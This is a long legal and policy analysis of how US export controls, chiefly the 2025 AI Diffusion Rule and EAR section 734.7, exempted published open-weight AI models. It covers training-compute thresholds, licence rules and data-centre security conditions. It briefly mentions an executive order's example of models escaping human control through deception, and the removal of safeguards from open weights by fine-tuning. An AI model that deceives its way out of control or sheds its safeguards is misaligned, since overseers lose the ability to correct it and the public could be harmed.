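# How United States AI export controls treat open-weight models

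## How US export controls work and why published information falls outside them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first US export control on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It required a licence to export the weights of the most heavily trained closed models and exempted every model whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. The department announced the rescission in May 2025, and the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026.

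The exemption for open models comes from a broader principle in US export law, which has long excluded information that anyone can already obtain. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, described its handling of open models as consistent with its general practice.

### The statute, the agency and the control list

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Act lets the President regulate exports of technologies and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of US persons, and directs the President to do so primarily through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Within Commerce, the Bureau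 of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), keeps the list of controlled items and decides on licences.

BIS can also change the regulations quickly, because ECRA allows it to do so without first asking for public comment. It invoked this power in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS invited comments afterwards and required compliance from 15 May.

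Two other departments run separate systems. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the Treasury administers sanctions against named countries and people, the State Department licenses weapons, and Commerce handles "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military, terrorist or police uses. Almost anything can be dual-use. Cremean's example is ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that farmers in the United States may trade even though it can be mixed with fuel to make a bomb. For emerging technologies, ECRA therefore requires the government to consider what foreign countries are developing, how a control would affect development at home, and whether it would slow the technology's spread. A control on information that is already public would probably do little to slow its spread.

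The Commerce Control List sorts items under five-character entry numbers (ECCNs). The first digit gives the field, and the letter gives the kind of item. For example, 3A090 covers advanced chips, with 3 for electronics and A for physical equipment. The letter D marks software and E marks technology, the EAR's term for the information needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS put model weights under E, in entry 4E091. Each entry lists the reasons for control that apply to an item. Those reasons and the destination together determine whether a shipment needs a licence, so a listing does not by itself prohibit export.

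An exporter who needs a licence may be able to avoid applying for one by using a licence exception, a standing permission open to anyone who meets its conditions. BIS created one such exception in January 2025 and kept it in November 2026. It lets companies send controlled chips to private manufacturers outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, provided that the recipient will develop, produce or warehouse such chips and not train AI on them.

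If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license, and a published review policy indicates in advance how BIS is likely to decide. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, BIS presumed approval of chip applications for the United States' closest partners. It applied a presumption of denial to those for China and other arms-embargoed countries, which means it refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to grant the license. For most other countries, BIS presumed approval up to a national quota of computing power and would refuse applications beyond it.

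A US-origin product that is not on the list is still subject to the EAR, as Cremean points out, and BIS can require a licence because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. Published information falls outside these catch-all controls as well as the list-based ones.

### Exports, reexports and deemed exports

Part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations defines the acts that can trigger a licence requirement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means, including email or file transfer. A reexport moves the item from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) changes the item's user or use within one foreign country. The same part lists activities that do not count as any of these, including sending end-to-end encrypted data under set conditions.

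Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Foreign persons include engineers on work visas, but not US citizens, permanent residents, or people with refugee or asylum status. A release can happen through conversation or by letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology.

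Foreign direct product rules extend the EAR to items made abroad, generally when they are made with specified US technology or software, or by a factory that depends on them. BIS has used these rules mainly for chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

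In January 2025 BIS applied the same idea to weights. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reproduces the wording, which includes the phrase "complete plant or 'major component' of a plant". Here the plant is a data centre and the major components are its chips, so a model that a French company trained in France on listed chips could fall under US law. This gave BIS jurisdiction over the model, but whether the company needed a licence still depended on where it meant to send the weights.

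### Model weights and training operations

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. The arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, is often public or can be reverse engineered. An untrained model produces nonsense. Training feeds it large amounts of data and gradually adjusts its weights until the outputs become useful. The finished weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and a suitable computer can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

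A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines and sell access instead. Customers of such a closed-weight model send questions over the internet and get answers back. BIS placed no new restrictions on this access in January 2025. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, counted Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that had released open-weight models by July 2024, though not always their best ones.

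Developers who publish weights cannot, as NTIA put it, rescind access to them, and they can no longer see how people use them. A company can delete its download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's disks. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, which BIS gave as a reason for strictness with closed models. Ordinary computers can store and copy weights, so a single diversion could put a model within anyone's reach.

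To decide which models were powerful enough to control, BIS counted training operations, the total number of calculations that go into training. A common rule of thumb for language models is

*training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule was 10^26, roughly two and a half times as much. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing the data.

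BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's capability. It reasoned that, for a fixed architecture, more computation goes with better performance, and that the figure is known early because developers set a budget of operations before they start. But two models with equal counts can differ a good deal in capability. BIS itself wrote that developers of closed models had private algorithmic advances that drew more capability from the same computation. It said it would consider better measures as they became available.

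### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR defines when published information falls outside the regulations. Unclassified technology or software qualifies if it "has been made available to the public" and this was done "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). The wording dates back to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

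The section then gives five examples of how to publish:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants them;
- libraries and other public collections;
- unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website open to the public;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that it become public if accepted.

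The words "such as" introduce the list, so other routes can qualify. For model weights the website is the one that matters.

Published material that meets the test is not "subject to the EAR", so it is outside BIS's jurisdiction, and BIS cannot use its catch-all controls to require a licence for it, whoever the recipient is. A licence exception, by contrast, only excuses the exporter from applying for a licence. The item remains under the regulations, including the exception's conditions and the catch-all controls.

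BIS has made two exceptions to its definition of published information. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, which include criteria for the corresponding source code. Files for making firearms also stay under the EAR if someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Neither exception mentions model weights, though the firearms one is the closer parallel because it concerns a digital file that does something when a machine runs it. The exceptions show that BIS can keep controlling a kind of file after publication if it thinks that kind is dangerous enough. Whether BIS could also block publication in advance is a constitutional question as well as a regulatory one.

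The phrase "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" is harder to apply, because many open-weight models come with conditions. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone pass on copies as long as the notices stay attached, so models under them easily meet the test. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 is more restrictive. It permits redistribution, but users must pass on the licence text, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and an attached policy forbids several uses, including military ones.

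These models still qualify as published under the plain wording of section 734.7, which concerns restrictions on spreading the material. A ban on military use restricts what a person does with a copy. The section's examples of published material include paid subscriptions and library collections, whose contents are mostly under copyright, so it can hardly require freedom from every legal condition. Official usage fits this reading. NTIA counted Meta's models among those with widely available weights, and BIS cited the NTIA report when it exempted open-weight models as a single class.

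The argument is weaker for the 700-million-user clause, which requires some companies to get Meta's permission. It fails for a licence that forbids recipients to share the weights, or for a download limited to applicants the developer approves. In February 2023, Meta distributed its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Section 734.7 does not specify who must make the material available, so on a literal reading even a leak can count as publication, though the leaker may have broken the law.

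Section 734.7 applies to each piece of information separately, so a developer who posts a model's weights but withholds its training data has published the weights, and they are outside the EAR. The section therefore does not support Cremean's distinction between open-source models, which she thinks export controls cannot reach, and open-weight models, which she considers slightly better protected because the developer keeps the source code and training data private.

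### One weights file in three situations

Suppose a US developer has trained a closed model using 2 × 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule is in force, and BIS is enforcing it.

If the developer emails the weights to a company in India, that is an export. If the Indian company later sends the file to Brazil, that is a reexport, and if it gives the file to another firm in Mumbai, that is an in-country transfer. Before BIS removed the entry for weights in November 2026, the email to India needed a licence, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The developer could have used a licence exception if the recipient had been a French company, or the Indian subsidiary of one, with the required security measures in place. The email no longer needs a licence because of the model's training operations, but the weights are still subject to the EAR, and the catch-all controls on users and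 uses still apply.

Next, the developer gives an Indian engineer on a work visa access to the file at its office in San Francisco. Access to the whole file releases the technology, whereas a glimpse of some numbers on a screen would reveal little. The release is a deemed export to India. The AI Diffusion Rule waived the licence requirement because the engineer's employer had its headquarters in the United States. The waiver also covered employers headquartered in the allied countries, such as Japan or Germany, but not a company headquartered in India, even if it employed the same engineer in San Francisco.

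Finally, the developer posts the weights on a public website under the Apache licence. Because the weights are now published, they are no longer subject to the EAR. A laboratory in Shanghai can download them without the developer or the website needing an export licence, even if BIS would have refused a licence to email them to that laboratory the day before. If the developer had chosen terms like Meta's and the laboratory broke them by putting the model to military use, the developer could try to sue, but BIS would have no export violation to pursue.

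## Why the government left published weights alone, 2023 to January 2025

Published weights fell outside the EAR because of a definition that BIS had written. BIS had already made exceptions to that definition for encryption software and firearm files, and it could have tried to add one for model weights. Between October 2023 and January 2025, the White House, Congress and two Commerce Department agencies considered the risks of powerful AI models. None of them restricted the publication of weights, and BIS gave its reasons in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule.

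### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting threshold

In the summer of 2023, the government worried mainly about theft of weights that companies kept secret. On 21 July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would guard their proprietary and unreleased weights. Meta, one of the seven, had released the weights of its Llama 2 model three days earlier.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. The order covered subjects from housing discrimination to national security, and it defined the kind of model that most concerned the government, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and works in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks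 that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. This was realistic for open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away.

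Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from the developers of such models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their weights from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave harmfully. Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

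Developers above the threshold had to report, but they could still publish their weights, and the order gave Commerce no power to stop them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations for the AI Diffusion Rule, but not the lower threshold for biological models. Yet BIS illustrated the danger of advanced AI with a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting help for making weapons. A specialised model of that kind might need far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the rule would then not have covered it, whether its weights were open or closed.

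### NTIA's report of July 2024

Section 4.6 of the order gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the President on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. NTIA, which did the work for Commerce, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events, and published its findings in July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

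NTIA measured what it called marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. If a terrorist can get the same help from a search engine, withholding the weights prevents very little. NTIA took this approach so that the government would not regulate open models more strictly than other systems that posed a similar risk.

In January 2024, RAND, a research organisation, reported on an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay submitted to the online forum LessWrong, quotes RAND's explanation that the models' outputs "generally mirrored information readily available on the internet". On that evidence, publishing the weights of those models would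 have added little to the biological risk. But RAND had tested the models of 2023, so its result could not establish how much help later ones would give.

NTIA did find concerns specific to open weights. A malicious user who has removed a model's safeguards can pass the altered copy to others and run it unobserved on a private machine. Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards, through cleverly worded prompts or the fine-tuning services some developers sell, but NTIA judged that open models had significantly fewer safeguards overall.

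Some of the benefits come from the same features. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to the developer. Researchers and small companies can adapt a model they could not afford to train, which spreads control of the market beyond a few large developers.

NTIA considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them, or accept or promote them, and it recommended monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". It advised the government to "actively monitor" the evidence by collecting information about models, comparing it with thresholds of concern, and acting if a model crossed them, for example by restricting access to its weights.

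This plan depended heavily on how long open models took to gain a capability after it first appeared in a closed one. NTIA regarded the leading closed models as good indicators of what open models might later do, and it asked the government to measure the delay. Suppose a closed model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If open models are a year behind, officials have about a year to decide whether to restrict the publication of models with that ability. If an open model gains the ability first, or only weeks later, officials have little or no time to act before the weights are published, and nobody can recall them afterward.

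NTIA acknowledged part of this problem, writing that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. Government also moves slowly. The consultation and report took nine months and led to a recommendation for continued monitoring. BIS can issue an export rule faster, but it would still need to agree with other departments on the evidence.

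### A bill on export powers and a proposal for reporting

In May 2024, while NTIA was writing its report, a bipartisan group led by Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act (Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act). The bill would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS express power to require licences for exporting certain AI systems. It would also have let BIS require licences for Americans who helped foreigners develop such systems.

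The sponsors argued that existing law did not give the government the authority it needed. The Act covers commodities, software and technology but does not mention AI models by name, so a company facing a licence requirement might have argued that a file of learned numbers is none of these. The bill would have removed that argument. Like the executive order, it defined covered systems by what they could do, regardless of how the developer distributed them, so a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model could have been covered.

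The committee approved the bill by a large majority later that month, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. BIS issued new controls without it, and *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) cited the existing Export Control Reform Act as their legal authority. BIS evidently thought it could already control closed weights, so the bill's failure does not explain why BIS left open weights alone. Clearer authority would still have made a more ambitious rule easier to defend.

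In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to make the executive order's reporting duty permanent. It would have required US companies to file quarterly reports on any training run of more than 10^26 operations that they had under way or planned to start within six months. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report. BIS would then have sent both groups questions about security, ownership of the weights and safety test results.

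The proposal would have required the same reports from developers whether or not they planned to publish their weights, so BIS would have learned of a very large open model before anyone could download it. That was close to the early warning that NTIA had recommended. But BIS never finalised the regulation, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register.

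### The reasoning in the preamble

The preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explains its choices, begins with the dangers of advanced AI. According to the bureau, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had found that AI models could lower the barriers to developing weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security had found that both governments and other groups could benefit from the lower barriers to such weapons.

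BIS said it was leaving open-weight models out because the best ones had so far been less capable than the best closed models. Their developers had used less computing power and lacked the closed developers' private methods. The law firm King & Spalding's summary of the rule, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), likewise describes closed models as historically more advanced.

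BIS wrote in the preamble that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). This judgement was qualitative, and "currently" limited it to the models of the time. BIS also adopted the substance of NTIA's advice, saying that the government would monitor the risks of open-weight models and act if they grew.

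This judgement fits awkwardly with the rest of the preamble. BIS expected large benefits from advanced models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions", and it wrote the rule's security requirements to create those conditions. Nobody validates the recipients of an open-weight model. BIS also warned in its press release on the rule that wider access to advanced tools would let malicious actors do serious harm, and open weights give wider access than any other form of release. The exemption makes sense only if open models were not yet capable enough for those dangers to outweigh their usefulness, so BIS's claim about the gap was important to its case.

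BIS relied on the same claim when it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. It argued that anyone planning to threaten US security "will have no incentive to divert" these models' weights, since they could download a better model for free. This reasoning is sound if the two models are good at the same things. But BIS compared models only by the number of operations used to train them, and a closed model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology or hacking.

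*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that BIS considered evasion a greater danger with weights than with chips, because a copy of the weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantly. That was an argument for strict controls on closed models. But developers of open models intend their weights to be copied, so a control would have to apply before publication to have much effect.

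### How far open models trailed

The best public evidence on the gap between open and closed models came from a November 2024 study by Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation. Epoch AI counted how many months open models took to match scores that closed models had reached on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The lag ranged from about 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, cites this range.

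Ben Cottier, who led Epoch AI's study, told TIME that open models lagged closed ones by about one year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4, a closed model that OpenAI had released about 16 months earlier, in March 2023. Epoch AI also compared the computation used to train the largest open and closed models and found a lag of about 15 months.

These figures support BIS's claim that open models were behind, but they are rough. A developer can raise a model's test scores by training it on similar questions, so the scores can overstate how capable it is in ordinary use. The study could also include only announced models, and the leading laboratories usually have stronger ones in development. Both problems would tend to make the measured lag too short. The wide range of lags is a bigger problem for a policy of monitoring. On tasks where the lag was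 22 months, the government would have had ample time to respond after a closed model revealed a risk, but 5 months is less time than NTIA took to write its report. Epoch AI later put the average lag at 3 months on a broader index of capability.

BIS's other measure in January 2025 was the number of training operations, with a threshold of 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, was well below it, and King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model above it. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not believe that any model, open or closed, yet met the conditions for control, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also found that no existing model reached the threshold, and it considered the requirements for weights lighter than leaked drafts of the rule had suggested.

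The exemption freed no existing model from a licence requirement, because every open-weight model then available was below the threshold of 10^26 operations. It could affect only future models, so its importance depended on how soon an open model would pass that threshold.

Epoch AI published a forecast on that question in January 2025, shortly after the rule came out. It extended the trend in training compute for the largest open models and estimated that one would pass 10^26 operations by about November 2025. The trend implied nearly fivefold growth each year after that.

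Epoch AI thought that Meta might get there sooner. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in October 2024 that the company was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 16,000 for Llama 3.1 405B. If Meta trained a model on 100,000 chips for as long as it had trained Llama 3.1, and used them equally efficiently, the total would come to

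*3.8 × 10^25 × (100,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 2.4 × 10^26*,

or more than twice the threshold. Neither calculation shows that such a model would be dangerous. They do show that BIS could expect its exemption to start making a practical difference within a year.

DeepSeek-V3 had already given reason to doubt that the number of training operations was a good guide to a model's capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the model's weights on 26 December 2024, less than three weeks before BIS released the rule. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations. This is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B and about a thirtieth of BIS's threshold, yet *The Open Weight Paradox* places the model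 close to GPT-4, a leading closed model of the previous year, on several tests. BIS had acknowledged that efficient methods could make computing power go further, but described them as an advantage of closed developers.

### Which reason would have been enough

BIS had given a factual reason for the exemption (open models trailed closed ones), a policy reason (the benefits of open models outweighed their risks) and a legal reason (published information is outside the EAR), but the exemption did not need all three.

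The legal reason was enough by itself to keep open weights out of the new control. *The Parting Blow*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives it as the reason for the exemption. It would have applied even if open models had been the most powerful in the world. But it depends on section 734.7 staying as it is, and it cannot explain why BIS chose not to amend that section in a rule that changed ten parts of the regulations.

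The policy judgement was enough to justify that choice. If publishing weights does more good than harm, BIS has no reason to write an exception for them, even if open models become as capable as closed ones. Someone who valued open research and competition very highly could have reached the same conclusion without considering the gap between open and closed models. BIS relied on the gap because it also gave weight to the risks.

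The gap between open and closed models made the policy judgement easier. Open models probably posed less risk than the closed ones BIS was about to control, and closed models would give some warning of what open models would later be able to do. But the gap would not have been enough to justify leaving published weights uncontrolled. A model can be a year behind the best and still help someone build a weapon, and the best models of a year earlier may already have been dangerous.

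The exemption would therefore not end automatically if open models caught up with closed ones. BIS's factual reason would be false and BIS would need to reconsider its policy judgement, but published weights would still be outside the EAR. To keep its promise to act, BIS would have to write a new rule changing what counts as published.

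## The January 2025 rule: how it separated closed from published weights

BIS excluded published weights in a two-sentence note under ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights. A company with a large closed model had to count the model's training operations, check whether either of two notes took the model out of the entry, and, if neither did, look for a licence exception or apply for a licence. BIS never enforced these provisions, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that they remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the Commerce Department announced their rescission.

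### Counting to 10^26

In the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the controlled item as "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". BIS also uses "parameters" to mean weights. The description contains no test of what the model can do. BIS chose this threshold partly because it expected a control on smaller models to be ineffective, since companies already stored the weights of those models all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

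A technical note uses a single-layer model to show where the factor of 6 in the rule of thumb for training operations comes from. A layer that connects I inputs to O outputs has N = I × O weights. To run one piece of data through it, a computer multiplies once and adds once for each weight, which takes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes another 4N, for a total of 6N operations per piece of data.

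A model with 1 trillion weights trained on about 33 trillion tokens would reach 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Developers had to count the operations the training method required, whatever hardware they used.

The count could also include operations spent training a different model. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability at much lower cost. To account for this, BIS set a ten percent threshold. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well.

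Suppose the company with the trillion-weight model trains a small model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, half of them generated by the large model. Training the small model takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 4.2 × 10^24, operations, which is far below the threshold. Generating the 5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^12), or 10^25, operations. Adding the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train the large model brings the total to about 2.1 × 10^26, so the small model is controlled.

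If the company had used an open-weight model of the same size to write the text, the total would have been about 1.4 × 10^25. If it had published the generated text, the total would have been 4.2 × 10^24. Publishing the generating model's weights or the text could therefore lower the total for a developer that kept its own weights private.

### Published models and models derived from them

In Note 1, BIS wrote that the entry, in line with section 734.7, did not control the parameters of any published model. The exclusion had no upper limit on size and required no notice or waiting period. Once its developer had posted the weights, a model trained with 10^27 operations would have been as free from the entry's controls as one trained with 10^24.

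Many companies download an open-weight model, train it further on their own data and keep the result to themselves. BIS needed a separate provision for these derived models because they are unpublished. The second sentence of Note 1 excluded them too, unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. That number comes from Note 2 and may be quite different from the number of operations used to train the model the company started with.

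The preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, while the note gives it as 2.5 × 10^25. The rule's Federal Register entry (2025) lists no correction, so the mismatch apparently stood. A lawyer would have used the note's figure, because the note is part of the regulation and the preamble only explains it. The larger figure also makes better sense because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26. The allowance would have stayed at that level until the reference number passed 10^26, then grown with the reference number.

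A company that exceeded the allowance did not automatically need a licence. The model's total operations, including the original developer's training, also had to reach 10^26. If a company added 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 4 × 10^25, it would have used twice the allowance, but the entry would not have covered the model because the total was only 9 × 10^25.

### The adjustable threshold

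BIS wrote Note 2 for closed models. It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to train one as capable as the best published model. BIS measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", meaning standard tests, and the estimate of operations had to assume the most efficient published training methods. If R stands for this reference number, a closed model was controlled when

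*training operations ≥ 10^26 and training operations ≥ R*.

While R was below 10^26, Note 2 made no difference. Once open models had pushed R above 10^26, R became the effective threshold.

The best open model counted under the rule whether Meta or a Chinese company published it, so a foreign developer could loosen the US control on closed American models by releasing a better open model.

Exporters usually classify their own products by comparing the specifications with the control list. A company's records would show how many operations it had used, but not the value of R, which BIS did not put in the rule. BIS let exporters classify a model themselves if they relied on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models. BIS did not promise that such opinions would be issued.

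A company could instead file a classification request under a new section 748.3(f), asking BIS to confirm that its model was outside the entry because it had used fewer operations than the best published model's capability required. This was the safer course for a company with a model near the threshold, and without published guidance it was the only one available under the note.

### Licences and the exception for allied countries

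A company whose model was still covered by the entry needed a licence to send the weights to any other country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS offered one exception to this requirement, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), in section 740.27. It covered recipients headquartered in the allied countries if they were located outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries and stored the weights under specified security conditions.

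The United States is on the list of allied countries, so an American developer could use the exception to keep weights in its own data centre in Brazil. BIS expected developers to need such arrangements to serve foreign customers well. The exporter had to make sure the facility was secure, but did not need the signed certification that BIS required for chips under the same exception.

For all other recipients, the company had to apply for a license. The regulation and the preamble differ on how BIS would have decided these applications. The regulation sets a presumption of denial based on where the recipient is headquartered, while the preamble describes a review policy based on the country of destination. The table applies both versions to some hypothetical recipients.

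| Recipient | Exception AIA | Review policy in the regulation | Review policy in the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| British company in London | Available with secure storage | No presumption stated | Presumption of approval |
| Its subsidiary in Brazil | Available with secure storage | No presumption stated | Presumption of denial |
| Its office in Shanghai | Not available | No presumption stated | Presumption of denial |
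| Brazilian company in São Paulo | Not available | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Its office in London | Not available | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval |

ArentFox Schiff's article in the National Law Review follows one passage of the preamble and describes a presumption of approval for allied countries and of denial everywhere else. In another passage, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights. When a preamble conflicts with the regulation, the regulation ordinarily prevails. A Brazilian company in Brazil would have faced a presumption of denial under the regulation and both passages.

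### Storage conditions

BIS took the storage conditions from paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of its guidelines for validated end users, the data-centre operators it approves in advance to receive large numbers of chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the guidelines in plain text.

Paragraph 14 covers the building and its computer systems. The facility had to meet the security controls associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. BIS allowed no windows in the core server areas. It also required either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

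Paragraph 15 concerns theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, and limit how much data could leave through each interface. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could give access only through a narrow, well-defined channel, such as one for sending questions and receiving answers.

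The six-month test is stricter than it may sound. At two bytes each, 1 trillion weights fill 2 × 10^12 bytes, and six months have about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds. The limit is therefore

*2 × 10^12 ÷ (1.6 × 10^7) = 125,000 bytes per second*.

A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second sends each user roughly 200 bytes a second. Its interface would reach the limit with a little over 600 users at once, so the operator of any popular service would have had to review and secure the interface against extraction.

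The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data centre under paragraph 18. BIS told operators to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Former employees of companies based in those places needed extra vetting.

Under a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), companies would have had 365 days from publication to meet the conditions in these three paragraphs and 120 days to comply with the rest of the rule. Between May 2025 and January 2026, an exporter could apparently have used the exception even if the recipient's data centre did not yet meet those conditions.

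### Foreign models and cloud providers

BIS thought the foreign direct product rule for weights (section 734.9(l)) was necessary because it had found many foreign developers using chips made with US technology, and because it believed nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips of this kind.

A developer could not avoid the rule by finishing a model on other hardware. BIS specified that the rule still applied after further training or quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. The rule also covered transfers within a foreign country. If one French company gave another company in France the weights of a controlled model trained there, the transfer would still need a US licence or the licence exception, with its American storage conditions.

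The rule applied to a foreign developer's weights only if they fell under entry 4E091, and Note 1 excluded published weights from that entry. The developer could therefore publish a model trained on US chips without a licence for the weights.

BIS also added a warning for cloud companies as number 28 on its list of "red flags", the signs that a customer may be about to break the rules. It concerned providers that help train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the allied countries. In a typical case from the preamble, an American cloud provider helps the US subsidiary of a foreign company train a model. Neither the training nor the handover is an export, because both take place in the United States, but the subsidiary may then send the model's weights to its parent. BIS warned that if the subsidiary did so without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

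The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A customer that planned to publish the weights would not have needed an export licence to publish them, but would still have needed one to send its parent company a copy beforehand.

### The intentional-publication clause

The guidelines for validated data centres also restricted what operators could do with their chips. Without permission from BIS, an operator could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the allied countries, or rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside them. The operator could fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. The 25 percent in Note 1 is measured against a different base.

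At the end of the guidelines, BIS added that nothing in them applied to or prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Without this clause, an operator might have worried that publishing weights would violate paragraph 8, which limited where it could store or transfer controlled weights. Posting a file on a public website sends copies to places that paragraph 8 would not have allowed.

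The word "intentional" matters because leaked weights may count as published under section 734.7. If thieves stole a model from a data centre and posted it online, the operator could not have used the clause to excuse poor security.

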